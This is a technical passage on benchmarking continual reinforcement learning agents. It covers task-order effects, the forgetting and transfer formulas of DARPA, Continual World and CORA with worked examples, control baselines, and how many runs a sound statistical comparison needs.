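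When the researchers instead drew a task at random for every episode, over the same 2 million steps in total, all three algorithms came close to their single-task success rates. One network could learn all four skills, so the difficulty came from training on them in sequence.

### The first task can dominate

The fullest evidence on how much of an order effect comes from the first block alone is from supervised learning. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict where road users would go on four kinds of road layout. They ran four learning methods through all 24 possible orders of the layouts, three times each, for 288 runs.

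Task order accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on newly learned tasks, while the choice of method accounted for 1 to 3 percent. But 90 to 99 percent of the order effect came from which task was first, and nearly all of that came from one task, urban merging. It had 5,378 records, at most a tenth as many as any other task. Networks that began with it missed the road user's true end point by an average of 21.5 metres, compared with 1 to 3 metres for networks that began with any other task. Urban merging caused much less trouble later in the sequence, when the network had already trained on other traffic data.

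This is probably relevant to the parking result, where parallel parking was also a poor first task. In the collecting example, D would be the risky variant to put first because it has dim light and three kinds of object. A designer can check for the problem by calculating the results with and without the first block, as Li and colleagues did. When they left out the first block, order explained about a quarter of the variation in error on new tasks, and random differences between runs explained about half.

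Li and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a change of ranking. Two of their task sequences differed only in the last two tasks, but the four methods ranked in exactly opposite order on them. The reversal came from random variation in the first block, which was the same task in both sequences, and not from the task order.

### Choosing which orders to run

The easiest solution is one fixed order that everyone uses, which makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. Continual World, a robot-arm benchmark, works this way, and its designers chose the order using a transfer matrix. However, testing in a single order doesn't show whether a result would hold in another. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) reran its method on the benchmark's ten tasks in one randomly chosen order and reports that it held up. This is a useful check,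 but it adds only one of the more than 3.6 million possible orders.

Researchers who use a fixed order may also fit their methods to it, and this can happen even in a study that varies the order. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on all six orders of three movement tasks, but chose the learning settings on just one of them. Comparing the orders did reveal that transfer ran mainly one way, which a single order could not have shown. Learning to hop or walk helped the agent learn to swim, but learning to swim gave little help with hopping or walking, and sometimes hurt.

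Random permutations, which the driving team used, are a better match for a deployed agent that cannot know what comes next. They may also make agents look better than an adversarial order would. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves, for linear models and tasks that one model can solve together, that expected forgetting under a random order shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, even if no task repeats. An adversarial fixed order has no such guarantee. The paper's bound is loose at the scale of a benchmark. One term falls as 7/(k − 1)^¼ after k tasks, so it takes about 24 million tasks to drop below 0.1. The other falls faster but is large when the model has many dimensions. A designer who cares about the worst case should report results for the worst order as well as the average over orders.

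All agents should face the same random orders, as they did in Chung and colleagues' tests with changing physics. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical language tasks, uses the same eight random orders for every method and compares the methods order by order.

Random draws can still be lopsided when there are few of them. With four lifetimes and four variants, the chance that each variant comes first exactly once is only about 9 percent. Running every order is the complete solution, and it is affordable for three variants (6 orders) or perhaps four (24), but five already have 120. A balanced set needs far fewer. Medical researchers use such sets in trials where each patient receives several treatments in turn. For variants A to D, four orders are enough:

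- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Across the set of orders, each variant appears once in every position and directly follows every other variant exactly once. The set does not balance the effects of variants that came two or three blocks earlier. The orders also work for a dispersed schedule, in which the agent can go through three of them in a row. The schedule at the start of this section uses the last three orders, and no variant appears twice in a row where one order ends and the next begins. If each lifetime starts one order further down the list than the previous lifetime, returning to the top after the last order, the rounds stay balanced too.

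For most tests, the best choice is a balanced set of block orders shared by all agents, with results for each starting variant reported next to the average. Some hypotheses need a particular order, however. To test whether an agent that learned in full light copes when the light dims, the designer has to put full light first in every lifetime. Only the parts of the order that the hypothesis leaves open, such as the order of the objects the agent learned about beforehand, should vary.

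## Computing forgetting and transfer

At the end of an agent's lifetime, the tester has a table of scores with a row for each evaluation block and a column for each variant. Several published sets of formulas turn this table into measures of forgetting and transfer, and they can give conflicting results for the same agent. The three most relevant here come from DARPA's lifelong learning programme, the robot-arm benchmark Continual World, and CORA, a package of benchmarks, learning methods and scoring code.

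Suppose the collecting agent learns variant A and then variant B, and the tester scores it on both variants before, between and after the two learning blocks. The illustrative scores below are shares of the best possible return.

| Evaluation block | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before any learning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1, after learning A | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2, after learning B | 0.60 | 0.90 |

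Learning A helped the agent with B before it had trained on B, and learning B did some harm to A.

### The DARPA suite

*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) specifies the programme's five scores step by step. In the formulas below, S(n, x) is the frozen agent's score on variant x in evaluation block n, which follows learning block n.

Performance maintenance (PM) measures forgetting:

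PM = average of [S(n, x) − S(m, x)]

Here m is the most recent learning block on x, and n runs over the later blocks in which the agent trained on something else. The tester averages the differences for each variant, then averages over the variants. Only A has a later evaluation in the table, so PM = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. A negative number means forgetting. Baker and colleagues describe the reference score S(m, x) in one passage as an average of recent training scores, but their pseudocode uses the evaluation score, as does this example. The evaluation score is better because an agent explores while it trains and may score below its real ability.

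Forward transfer (FT) is a ratio of two evaluation scores:

FT = S(n, y) / S(n − 1, y)

In this formula the agent trains on x in block n and has not yet trained on y. Learning A raised the score on B from 0.10 to 0.30, so the ratio is 3. The suite uses each pair of variants only once, so a condensed schedule of four variants gives six ratios to average. New and colleagues warn that the result means little if the block on x was too short for the agent to learn much.

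Backward transfer (BT) is the same ratio for a variant the agent has already learned. In the table it is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. It covers a single learning block, so the tester can trace the loss on A to the training on B. Performance maintenance covers the whole stretch since the agent last trained on A. Baker and colleagues' pseudocode for backward transfer starts its list of learned tasks at the second block, so taken literally it would skip A here, although New and colleagues' example includes the first task. Anyone who codes the metric from this pseudocode should check how it handles the first block.

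The other two scores compare the agent's learning blocks with the learning curve of a single-task expert. Suppose that during its block on B, the agent's score rises in a straight line from 0.30 to 0.90. The expert starts at 0.10, reaches 0.90 a quarter of the way through the same amount of experience, and stays there. The agent averages 0.60 over the block and the expert 0.80. Relative performance (RP) is the ratio of the summed scores:

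RP = agent's total / expert's total = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

Sample efficiency (SE) combines how high each learner gets with how soon it gets there:

SE = (V_agent / V_expert) × (E_expert / E_agent)

V is the highest point of the smoothed learning curve, and E is the amount of experience before that point. Both learners peak at 0.90, the expert after a quarter of the block and the agent at the end, so SE = 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Noise can change SE a lot. The expert's curve is flat for the last three quarters of the block, so a lucky run of episodes near the end would move its highest point there and raise SE to 1. This sensitivity to noise may have contributed to the spread in the driving system's sample efficiency on the condensed schedule, which averaged 10.02 with a standard deviation of 13.88.

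New and colleagues recommend smoothing each learning curve, clamping the highest and lowest tenth of values, and rescaling the scores to run from 1 to 101 before computing forgetting and transfer. The driving system's average maintenance score of −2.21 on the dispersed schedule is therefore a loss of about two points on a hundred-point range. The agent's and expert's scores set the range, so if neither learns a variant, the procedure stretches their random variation to fill the whole scale.

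### Ratios and contrasts

The transfer ratio of 3 depends heavily on B's low starting score. If B had started at 0.01 instead of 0.10, and everything afterwards had gone the same way, the ratio would be 30. Baker and colleagues had assumed that scores near zero would be rare. They were not, so the suite gained a second formula, the contrast:

Contrast(a, b) = (a − b) / (a + b)

When scores are never negative, the contrast ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no change. In the worked table, the contrast is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.5. If the starting score were 0.01 instead of 0.10, it would be 0.94. The contrast for backward transfer is −0.14.

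New and colleagues define both kinds of transfer with contrasts, while Baker and colleagues report ratios because they are easier to interpret. A reader has to check which one a paper uses, because a value of 0.5 means that performance tripled if it is a contrast, but halved if it is a ratio.

A contrast also works when the starting score is exactly zero, but it then equals 1 for any improvement, so an agent that goes from 0 to 0.01 gets the same contrast as one that goes from 0 to 0.90. The 1-to-101 scale also avoids zeros, but its range is arbitrary and affects the ratio. If a raw score of 0 becomes 1 and a raw score of 1 becomes 101, the rise from 0.01 to 0.30 gives a ratio of 31 / 2, or 15.5. With a scale from 10 to 110, the same rise gives 40 / 11, or 3.6.

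Averaging ratios can also be misleading. If one variant's score doubles and another's halves, the ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, which looks like a gain, while the contrasts of 0.33 and −0.33 average zero. Noise alone can have the same effect. If learning changes nothing and a variant is equally likely to score 0.1 or 0.2 in every evaluation, the four equally likely ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 0.5, which average 1.125.

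### Continual World's formulas

In Continual World, each task gets one learning block of the same length, and Wołczyk and colleagues measure performance as a success rate between 0 and 1. Average performance is the mean success rate over all tasks at the end of the sequence, which is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75 in the worked table.

Forgetting for a task is its score at the end of its own block minus its score at the end of the sequence:

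F = score after own block − final score

For A, forgetting is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A loss is positive here, the opposite sign to performance maintenance. Forgetting for B, the last task, is zero by definition. Wołczyk and colleagues average over all tasks, which gives 0.10 for the sequence. Pan and colleagues give a current version of the formula that leaves out the last task and counts any gain as zero. It gives 0.20 for the same agent. With 20 tasks, leaving out the last one makes little difference, but counting gains as zero still matters. If half the tasks gain 0.1 and half lose 0.1, perhaps through noise, the average forgetting is 0.05 instead of 0.

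Forward transfer in Continual World measures how fast the agent learns a task during that task's own block. It compares the area under the agent's learning curve with the area under the curve of an agent that trained on the task alone:

FT = (AUC − AUC_ref) / (1 − AUC_ref)

AUC is the average score over the block. In the example, the agent averages 0.60 on B and the expert 0.80, so FT = −0.20 / 0.20 = −1. FT can be at most 1 but has no fixed lower limit. The denominator gives easy tasks more weight. For example, a shortfall of 0.05 gives −0.1 when the expert averages 0.50 and −1 when it averages 0.95. If the expert averages exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, so Wołczyk and colleagues avoid trivial tasks.

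Wołczyk and colleagues use their transfer matrix to calculate a reference value for how much transfer to expect. For each task, they take the highest transfer from any single earlier task in the sequence, then average these values across tasks. For the 20-task sequence, the result is 0.46. An agent that remembers everything useful should do at least this well, and one that combines lessons from several tasks could do better.

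*Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) points out that neither forgetting nor forward transfer is well defined when the boundaries between tasks are blurry, as in the gradual schedules described earlier.

### CORA's formulas

Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, chose formulas that need no single-task runs, because those runs would roughly double the computing. Their software pauses training at regular intervals and scores the agent on every task for ten episodes. The two main formulas are

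isolated forgetting of task i = 10 × [r(i, j − 1) − r(i, j)] / |max r(i)|, for a task i learned before task j

zero-shot forward transfer to task i = 10 × [r(i, j) − r(i, j − 1)] / |max r(i)|, for a task i learned after task j

r(i, j) is the score on task i just after the agent has trained on task j, and max r(i) is its best score on task i during the run. The factor of 10 only makes the numbers shorter to print. If the agent never beat the scores in the worked table, forgetting of A is 10 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 2.5 and transfer to B is 10 × 0.20 / 0.90 = 2.2. With a starting score of 0.01 on B, transfer would rise only to 3.2, because the denominator is the agent's best score instead of its starting score.

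Dividing by the agent's own best score means the forgetting score doesn't reflect the absolute size of the drop. An agent that peaks at 0.05 and falls to 0.01 has a forgetting score of 8, the same as an agent that peaks at 0.80 and falls to 0.16.

"Isolated" means that each number covers the effect of one learning block. Suppose the sequence continues with variant C, and the score on A goes from 0.80 to 0.60 during the block on B, then to 0.55 during the block on C. The formula gives 2.5 for B and 0.6 for C. The sum of the unrounded values, divided by 10, equals Continual World's forgetting for A divided by 0.80. In the first version of the paper, Powers and colleagues measured the loss from the best score after any earlier block, which would give 3.1 for C and so attribute to C the loss that occurred during B. They also measured transfer relative to the untrained agent. The two versions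 report forgetting of 5.6 and 2.3 on the Atari sequence for the same unprotected agent, so a tester who compares a new result with a published one has to know which version the published one comes from.

The three families need different blocks and different extra runs:

| Score | Opening evaluation | Other evaluations | Single-task expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA performance maintenance | no | after every learning block, on variants already learned | no |
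| DARPA forward transfer | yes | after every learning block, on variants not yet learned | no |
| DARPA backward transfer | no | after every learning block, on variants already learned | no |
| DARPA relative performance, sample efficiency | no | none, only scores from the learning blocks | yes |
| Continual World average performance | no | at the end, on all tasks | no |
| Continual World forgetting | no | after the task's own block and at the end | no |
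| Continual World forward transfer | no | regularly during the task's own block | yes |
| CORA isolated forgetting | no | after every learning block, with regular tests to find the best score | no |
| CORA zero-shot forward transfer | yes | after every learning block, with regular tests to find the best score | no |

### Losses that an average can hide

An agent can lose a skill and regain it before the curriculum ends. Suppose its score on A is 0.80 after learning A, 0.30 after learning B, and 0.80 again after learning C. Continual World's forgetting is 0 because the formula uses only the first and last of these scores. CORA's two values are 6.25 and −6.25, which also average 0. DARPA's performance maintenance is the average of −0.50 and 0, or −0.25, which reflects the temporary loss. Backward transfer as a ratio is misleading here, because the two ratios, 0.375 and 2.67, average 1.52, which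 suggests that later learning helped.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define forgetting without using scores at all. They measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

CF = Σ μ_old(s) × d(π_new(·|s), π_old(·|s))

The sum runs over all states s. The weight μ_old(s) is the share of time the old policy spent in state s, and d measures the distance between the two policies' action probabilities. Suppose d runs from 0 to 1, and the old policy spent 10 percent of its time near a ditch where the new policy always chooses a different action. If the policies agree everywhere else, CF is 0.10. Weighting by the new policy's time instead could hide this change, because a new policy that no longer goes near the ditch would give those states no weight.

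This measure can detect a change in behaviour before it affects the score. It also counts harmless changes, such as walking around the other side of a wall. Sun and colleagues define a second version that compares value estimates, but they prefer the policy version because value estimates depend on the scale of each task's rewards.

### A head start, faster learning or a better final level

In the DARPA suite and CORA, "forward transfer" means how much earlier training improves the agent's performance on a new variant before it trains on that variant. In Continual World, it means faster learning once training on the variant begins. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) defines it as the agent's score on a task after training on the whole sequence up to it, minus the score of the same model trained on that task alone.

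The agent in the worked table has a good head start on B but learns B more slowly than the expert. By comparison, suppose a second agent gains nothing on B from learning A and starts the block at 0.10. If it reaches 0.90 after a tenth of the block and stays there, it averages 0.86 over the block.

| Meaning of forward transfer on B | Agent with the head start | Agent that learns fast |
|---|---|---|
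| head start, as a DARPA ratio | 3 | 1 |
| head start, as CORA's score | 2.2 | 0 |
| faster learning, Continual World | −1 | 0.30 |
| better final level | 0 | 0 |

A paper could therefore report strong forward transfer for either agent, or none for both. Pan and colleagues warn against confusing the head-start versions with the area-based one.

The DARPA results include cases of both kinds. One team's image classifier used a component called META-KFO, designed to speed up adaptation to new tasks. Its forward transfer was 1.00 with a standard deviation of zero, because the component has no effect until the system has seen data from the new task. But its relative performance was 2.38 and its sample efficiency 3.40, so it learned much faster than the experts. The same team's final robot agent, which searched simulated homes for objects, had a forward transfer of 3.11, but its relative performance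 was 0.88 and its sample efficiency 0.83.

The choice of variants can also give an agent a head start. Four of the six StarCraft variants involved combat with similar rewards, and the StarCraft team expected even an agent without any lifelong learning method to score well on this metric.

The choice of transfer measure also affects whether agents that forget less appear to transfer more. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, note that recent studies had found little correlation between the two, and they attribute this to how those studies measured transfer. Methods that prevent forgetting restrict how the network can change, which slows learning on a new task even when the network's internal representations are useful. When Chen and colleagues instead measured how easily a learner could pick up the new task from the representations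 alone, less forgetting did go with better transfer. Their tests used image classification, so the result may not carry over to agents. A designer needs the head start to know how an agent will behave when it first meets a new variant, or the area under the curve if the concern is how much training it takes.

### What the DARPA programme found

Baker and colleagues count a score as lifelong learning if it is above 0 for performance maintenance, or above 1 for any of the other four scores. They applied these thresholds to 18 configurations, each a version of one team's system in a particular test. Performance maintenance met its threshold in only 3 configurations, and forward transfer in 13.

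The paper's text reports that the systems met the thresholds in 52 of 90 cases, but the caption of the table of statistical tests gives 45 of 85. Eighteen configurations with five scores each make 90, so the caption's total appears to leave out one configuration. Counting the results in that table that are significantly above the threshold at the 5 percent level gives 49: 3 for maintenance, 13 for forward transfer, 9 for backward transfer, 10 for relative performance and 14 for sample efficiency. Readers who repeat the count have to check the direction of each result, because for one team the table also prints very small p-values where the score was significantly below the threshold.

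Baker and colleagues attribute the gap between maintenance and forward transfer to the conflict between keeping old skills and acquiring new ones, but the thresholds are probably also part of the reason. An agent that has just learned a variant scores near its maximum and can mostly only get worse, while an agent that has never trained on a variant scores near its minimum and can mostly only improve. Noise also tends to push an average ratio above 1, as in the earlier example, but it has no such effect on a difference. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their standard of perfect memory and perfect transfer can penalise a system too heavily.

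The counts also don't show the size of each failure. The driving system on the condensed schedule and an early version of the home-search agent both missed the maintenance threshold, but the first averaged −0.24 and the second −60.1. The home-search agent's developers used the scores to improve it. They dropped a module that gave the agent extra rewards for exploring and switched to a method that splits the network's knowledge into shared and task-specific parts. Maintenance rose to −14.0 and, after more tuning, to 4.4.

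During that last step, sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83. Baker and colleagues see this as evidence of a new trade-off between learning quickly and learning robustly. The evidence is weak, since the earlier figure had a standard deviation of 1.96, which is larger than the drop.

Baker and colleagues also computed Spearman's rank correlation between each pair of the five scores. It is 1 when two scores rank all results in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Forward transfer and relative performance had the strongest correlation, at 0.45. Maintenance and backward transfer correlated at only 0.33, although both respond to forgetting, and relative performance and sample efficiency correlated at 0.36. Maintenance and sample efficiency correlated at −0.25, which Baker and colleagues cite as support for the trade-off, but a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when there are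 ten pairs to test.

Baker and colleagues conclude that testers need all five scores because each one adds information. The low correlations between the scores fit that view, but two noisy measurements of the same ability would also correlate weakly. The correlations therefore do not establish that the suite measures five separate abilities.

### The recovery score that failed

The programme also tried a sixth score, performance recovery, which uses the line fitted to recovery times mentioned earlier. Recovery time is the number of learning experiences the agent needs to regain the average performance it had over the last tenth of its previous block on the variant. The score is the slope of the line, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

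For example, suppose the agent needs 200, 150 and 40 episodes to recover in three successive blocks on the same variant. New and colleagues recommend the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between every pair of points. The slopes here are −50, −110 and −80. Their median is −80, so the score is 80.

When an agent never recovers, New and colleagues set its recovery time to one more than the length of the block. An agent that never recovers in three blocks of 300 episodes has times of 301, 301 and 301, which give a slope of 0. An agent that returns at full strength every time has times of 0, 0 and 0, which also give a slope of 0, so complete failure and complete success get the same score.

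The score also needs many repetitions of each variant. A dispersed schedule gives only two recovery times per variant, so a single unlucky block can reverse the result. The score is noisy because its target is a noisy average, the time when the agent reaches that target depends on another noisy curve, and the slope is a difference between such times. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any score built on other estimates in this way. They considered a statistical test designed for highly variable results but lacked the computing power to run it. New and colleagues judged the score too variable to be very useful. Listing the recovery times themselves, and marking where the agent never recovered, would avoid most of these problems.

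### A perfect score for an agent that never learned

Suppose an agent scores 0.10 on A and B in every evaluation because its learning rate is zero or its reward signal is broken. It has nothing to forget, so its forgetting scores are perfect. The table compares it with the agent from the worked example, assuming the single-task experts finish at 0.90 on both variants.

| Score | Agent that never learned | Agent in the worked example |
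|---|---|---|
| DARPA performance maintenance | 0 | −0.20 |
| DARPA backward transfer | 1 | 0.75 |
| Continual World forgetting of A | 0 | 0.20 |
| CORA isolated forgetting of A | 0 | 2.5 |
| average final performance | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| final performance relative to experts | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| DARPA relative performance on B | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Continual World forward transfer on B | −3.5 | −1 |

An agent that never learned looks good on the measures in the first four rows, but its failure to learn is visible in the last four. Average performance is the easiest of these companion measures to obtain because it requires no extra runs. In their StarCraft work, Sur and colleagues report the agent's reward relative to a single-task expert on all tasks at the end, on the tasks it has already seen, and on those it has not. An agent that never learned would do badly on all three.

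Sample efficiency (SE) is unreliable because an agent that never learned can score well on it. Such an agent has a flat, noisy curve whose highest point can fall anywhere. If the curve peaks at 0.10 after a hundredth of the block, while the expert reaches 0.90 after a quarter of it, then SE = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.25 / 0.01) = 2.8, well above the threshold. New and colleagues restrict the score to tasks on which performance has levelled off, but a flat curve passes that check.

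CORA's scores are also unstable when an agent learns almost nothing. If its best return on a task is 0.02 and random variation lowers its return from 0.02 to 0.01, its forgetting is 5. Powers and colleagues had this problem with CHORES, a set of household tasks in a simulated home that their agents barely learned. In the sequence that changed the room, one method's forgetting was −1.7 with a standard error of 1.7. They note that both scores mean less when returns are low.

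Baker and colleagues included every run in their results, even those in which the system had not learned its tasks, and they recommend that future testers set a simple performance threshold to identify such runs. Reporting the share of runs that pass is safer than dropping the ones that fail, which would make a method that fails half the time look as good as one that always works.

Another check is to compute the same scores for an agent that cannot have retained anything. *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of conversation systems that learn one subject area after another, includes a model whose weights are reset to random values at the start of each new area. This model's forgetting and transfer scores serve as lower bounds for the methods being tested.

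An agent's design can also guarantee zero forgetting. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports forgetting for only two of the methods it compares, because all the others store the weights they learned for each task and know which task they face. Those methods cannot forget, even if they learned a task badly. For them, the useful measures to report with average performance are of storage, such as the size of the network after the last task and the memory it needs. Pan and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure of storage, so a tester has to choose one and report it alongside the scores.

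## Setting baselines and repeating the runs

An agent may score low on a variant at the end of a curriculum because the variant is too hard to learn at all, the agent's network is too small to hold every variant, the agent can't tell which variant it faces, or it learned the variant and then forgot it. A tester can separate these causes by running simpler agents, called controls or baselines, on the same variants.

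### What each control rules out

The simplest control is an agent that acts at random and never learns. Its score is the lower baseline, which is rarely zero, because an agent moving at random through variant A still picks up some blue objects. In the last section's worked example, the collecting agent ended with 0.60 on A. If a random agent scores 0.10 there and an expert 0.90, the collecting agent has covered (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 63 percent, of the distance between them. An untrained network gives a slightly different lower baseline, since it may repeat almost the same action in every state, so the tester should report which one they used.

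The single-task expert shows whether an agent can learn the variant and roughly how high it can score. In *CRoSS*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, Denker and Gepperth (2026) trained a wheeled robot to push some objects and stop short of others. Experts scored about 21 to 23 points on tasks with an object to push, but only 11 to 12 on the others, because approaching an object earns less reward than pushing it. Without the experts' scores, a tester could see a 12 on one of those other tasks and wrongly conclude that the robot had only half learned it.

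An expert needs the same network, settings and starting point as the agent under test. The driving team that Baker and colleagues describe trained ten experts per task, each starting from the same "ready-to-deploy" state as the lifelong agent, so any earlier training was the same for both. An agent that carries over useful skills can still beat the expert's score, as the driving agent did.

Training on all the variants at once shows whether one agent can hold them all. Pitzalis and colleagues ran this control on three simulated robots, switching between them at every step:

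| Robot | Trained alone | All three, separate outputs | All three, shared output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,512 | 1,224 | 1,112 |
| Walker2d | 4,681 | 3,719 | 3,396 |
| Swimmer | 362 | 361 | 361 |

A continual learner that finished with a score of 1,200 on Hopper would seem to have lost two thirds of its skill compared with the expert, but almost none compared with joint training.

Joint training isn't always an upper bound on performance either. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained large pretrained robot models on one manipulation task after another, with no special method to prevent forgetting. The models forgot little and often outperformed a model trained on all the tasks together.

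An agent reset at each switch starts every learning block with a new network, so nothing it learned earlier can help or hurt. If the agent under test learns a variant faster than the reset agent, its earlier learning helped. In a condensed schedule, the reset agent's learning curve on each variant is the same as the expert's, so one set of runs can serve as both controls. In a dispersed schedule the curves differ, because the reset agent starts over in each of a variant's three blocks while the expert keeps what it learned in the earlier ones.

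Sun and colleagues build this comparison into the agent. When a task arrives, their agent tests three starting points and chooses the best: a new random network, the network from the previous task, and a "meta" network that carries knowledge across tasks. The agent tests all three because continuing from the previous network works well when tasks are similar but can be worse than starting from a new random network when they are not.

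The last control, plain continued training, uses one network throughout with no protection against forgetting. The performance it loses shows how large a problem the curriculum poses. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* also uses its forward transfer as the minimum that more advanced methods should match.

Saving a copy of the policy after each task changes what some of these controls measure. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (2025), in which agents learn from recorded data, runs the reset agent in two forms. One applies its latest policy to every task. The other keeps a separate policy for each task, so it cannot forget, but its memory grows with the number of tasks. The benchmark makes the same distinction for continued training.

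### Reading the controls together

In the table below, "low" means close to the random agent and "high" means close to a good score for that variant. A dash means the result doesn't affect the diagnosis. The last two score columns show results for plain continued training.

| Expert | All variants at once | All at once, with task label | Plain training, just after the variant's block | Plain training, at the end | Likely fault |
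|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | – | – | – | – | the variant, or the learner's settings |
| high | low | high | – | – | a missing task cue |
| high | low | low | – | – | the agent's capacity |
| high | high | high | low | low | old learning that obstructs new learning |
| high | high | high | high | low | forgetting |
| high | high | high | high | high | none, but the variants do not test retention |

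"Capacity" here covers both a network that is too small and a training method that handles mixed experience poorly. The tester can tell them apart by enlarging the network and repeating the joint run. For Hopper, giving each robot its own outputs raised the score only from 1,112 to 1,224, so a missing cue explains little of the loss.

Leaving out the joint run makes it less certain that forgetting caused a low score. In one test, Denker and Gepperth trained a robot arm to reach ten target positions in turn. The agent reached 100 percent accuracy on each target when it trained on that target alone, but averaged only about 11 percent after the full sequence with a replay buffer of 5,000 steps. They attribute the gap to catastrophic forgetting. The single-target runs show that each target can be learned, and the agent could see the target's position, so it probably wasn't missing a cue about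 which target to reach. But they did no joint run to check whether this small network could learn all ten targets together.

Another possible explanation is that the agent never learned some targets precisely during the sequence. In a faster version of the test without simulated physics, the average reward per step fell only from 0.63 just after each target's own block to 0.59 at the end. This small drop suggests that explanation, although accuracy need not follow reward closely.

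For variants A to D with 900 episodes per variant, the controls add three runs of 3,600 learning episodes each: one shared by the reset agent and the experts, one for joint training and one for plain training. Only plain training has to be repeated for every order of the blocks, because the experts and the joint agent don't train on the blocks in sequence.

### How many lifetimes to run

Two lifetimes of the same agent can give very different scores. The networks start with different random weights, the agents explore differently and meet different episodes, and the order of the variants may change. In their appendix on statistical reliability, Baker and colleagues treat a score as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and ask how many lifetimes are needed to detect an error of size δ in the estimated mean. The usual formula is

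n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (σ / δ)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 1.28 to a 90 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Baker and colleagues set δ equal to σ by default, which gives 10.5 lifetimes, rounded up to 11. They expect this to be an underestimate and advise running more if possible.

Eleven lifetimes are enough to detect only large effects. The driving system's performance maintenance on the condensed schedule had a standard deviation of 5.73 on a range of about a hundred points, so 11 lifetimes would be enough to reliably detect a true average 5.73 points from zero. The team measured an average of −0.24.

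A tester who wants a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 2 points can calculate

n = (1.96 × 5.73 / 2)² = 31.5

or 32 lifetimes. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. When the tester has to estimate it from the same lifetimes, the multiplier rises slightly above 2 and the answer becomes 34. The team ran 33, so its interval runs from about −2.3 to 1.8. The system may have forgotten a little, or improved a little.

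The next table shows how wide the interval would be for an agent this noisy with the numbers of runs that researchers commonly use:

| Lifetimes | 95% interval | Where this number appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±14.2 | Powers and colleagues, household tasks |
| 5 | ±7.1 | Powers and colleagues, their other benchmarks |
| 11 | ±3.8 | Baker and colleagues' default |
| 20 | ±2.7 | Wołczyk and colleagues, typical number |
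| 34 | ±2.0 | the example above |
| 127 | ±1.0 | |

Comparing two agents takes more runs, because both averages are noisy. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between two agents this noisy, a tester needs about 173 lifetimes of each. If both agents face the same orders and random seeds, and their scores in matching lifetimes have a correlation of 0.5, about 87 pairs are enough.

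Other systems are much less noisy. One team's image classifier had a standard deviation of 1.12 for the same score, so four lifetimes would give an interval of plus or minus 2. Because noise differs this much between systems, a short pilot is worthwhile, but ten lifetimes give only a rough estimate. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. Testers who take the figure from a published paper should check whether the number after the ± sign is a standard deviation or a standard error. Baker and colleagues report an average maintenance of −5.68 for a StarCraft system in two tables, once with ±5.04 and once with ±2.13, and the second figure is a standard error, according to its caption.

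A few extreme lifetimes can also make a test based on the average unreliable. In such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest counting the lifetimes that pass the threshold and testing the count. Suppose 22 of 33 lifetimes show no forgetting. If passing and failing were equally likely, a result at least this good would occur about 4 percent of the time. This test shows that a typical lifetime passes, but it doesn't measure how badly the others failed, so a tester concerned about rare, severe failures also needs to report the worst lifetimes.

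### What changing the order adds

The figure of 5.73 combines two sources of variation, because the driving team used random orders of tasks and variants. Some of the variation comes from the order and the rest from chance differences between runs with the same order. Variances add, so

total variance = variance between orders + variance within an order

Suppose repeated runs of a single order had a standard deviation of 4 (an illustrative number). The total variance is 5.73² ≈ 32.8, of which 16 would come from variation within an order and the remaining 16.8, about half, from the order itself.

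This affects how a tester should divide 32 lifetimes between different orders and repeat runs. With m random orders and r runs of each, the variance of the average is 16.8/m + 16/(m × r). Running 32 different orders once each gives a standard error of about 1.0, while running four orders eight times each gives about 2.2. Running one order 32 times gives an apparent standard error of only 0.7, but this leaves out all the variation between orders, so the result holds only for that order. A balanced set of four orders, like the earlier one for variants A to D, does better than four random ones.

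The driving system's maintenance score was less variable on the dispersed schedule, with a standard deviation of 3.16. Each dispersed lifetime contains three random orders, and averaging over them may partly explain the lower variability. At that level of noise, 13 lifetimes are enough for an interval of plus or minus 2.

Adding evaluation episodes doesn't replace adding lifetimes. Testing a frozen agent on 500 episodes instead of 50 measures that agent more accurately, but it doesn't show how much results vary from one lifetime to the next.

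### Tuning without seeing the future

Before a test, researchers choose an agent's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate, replay buffer size and how often it explores. They usually try many combinations over the whole curriculum and keep the best. Wołczyk and colleagues, for example, chose the settings that maximised average performance at the end of the sequence.

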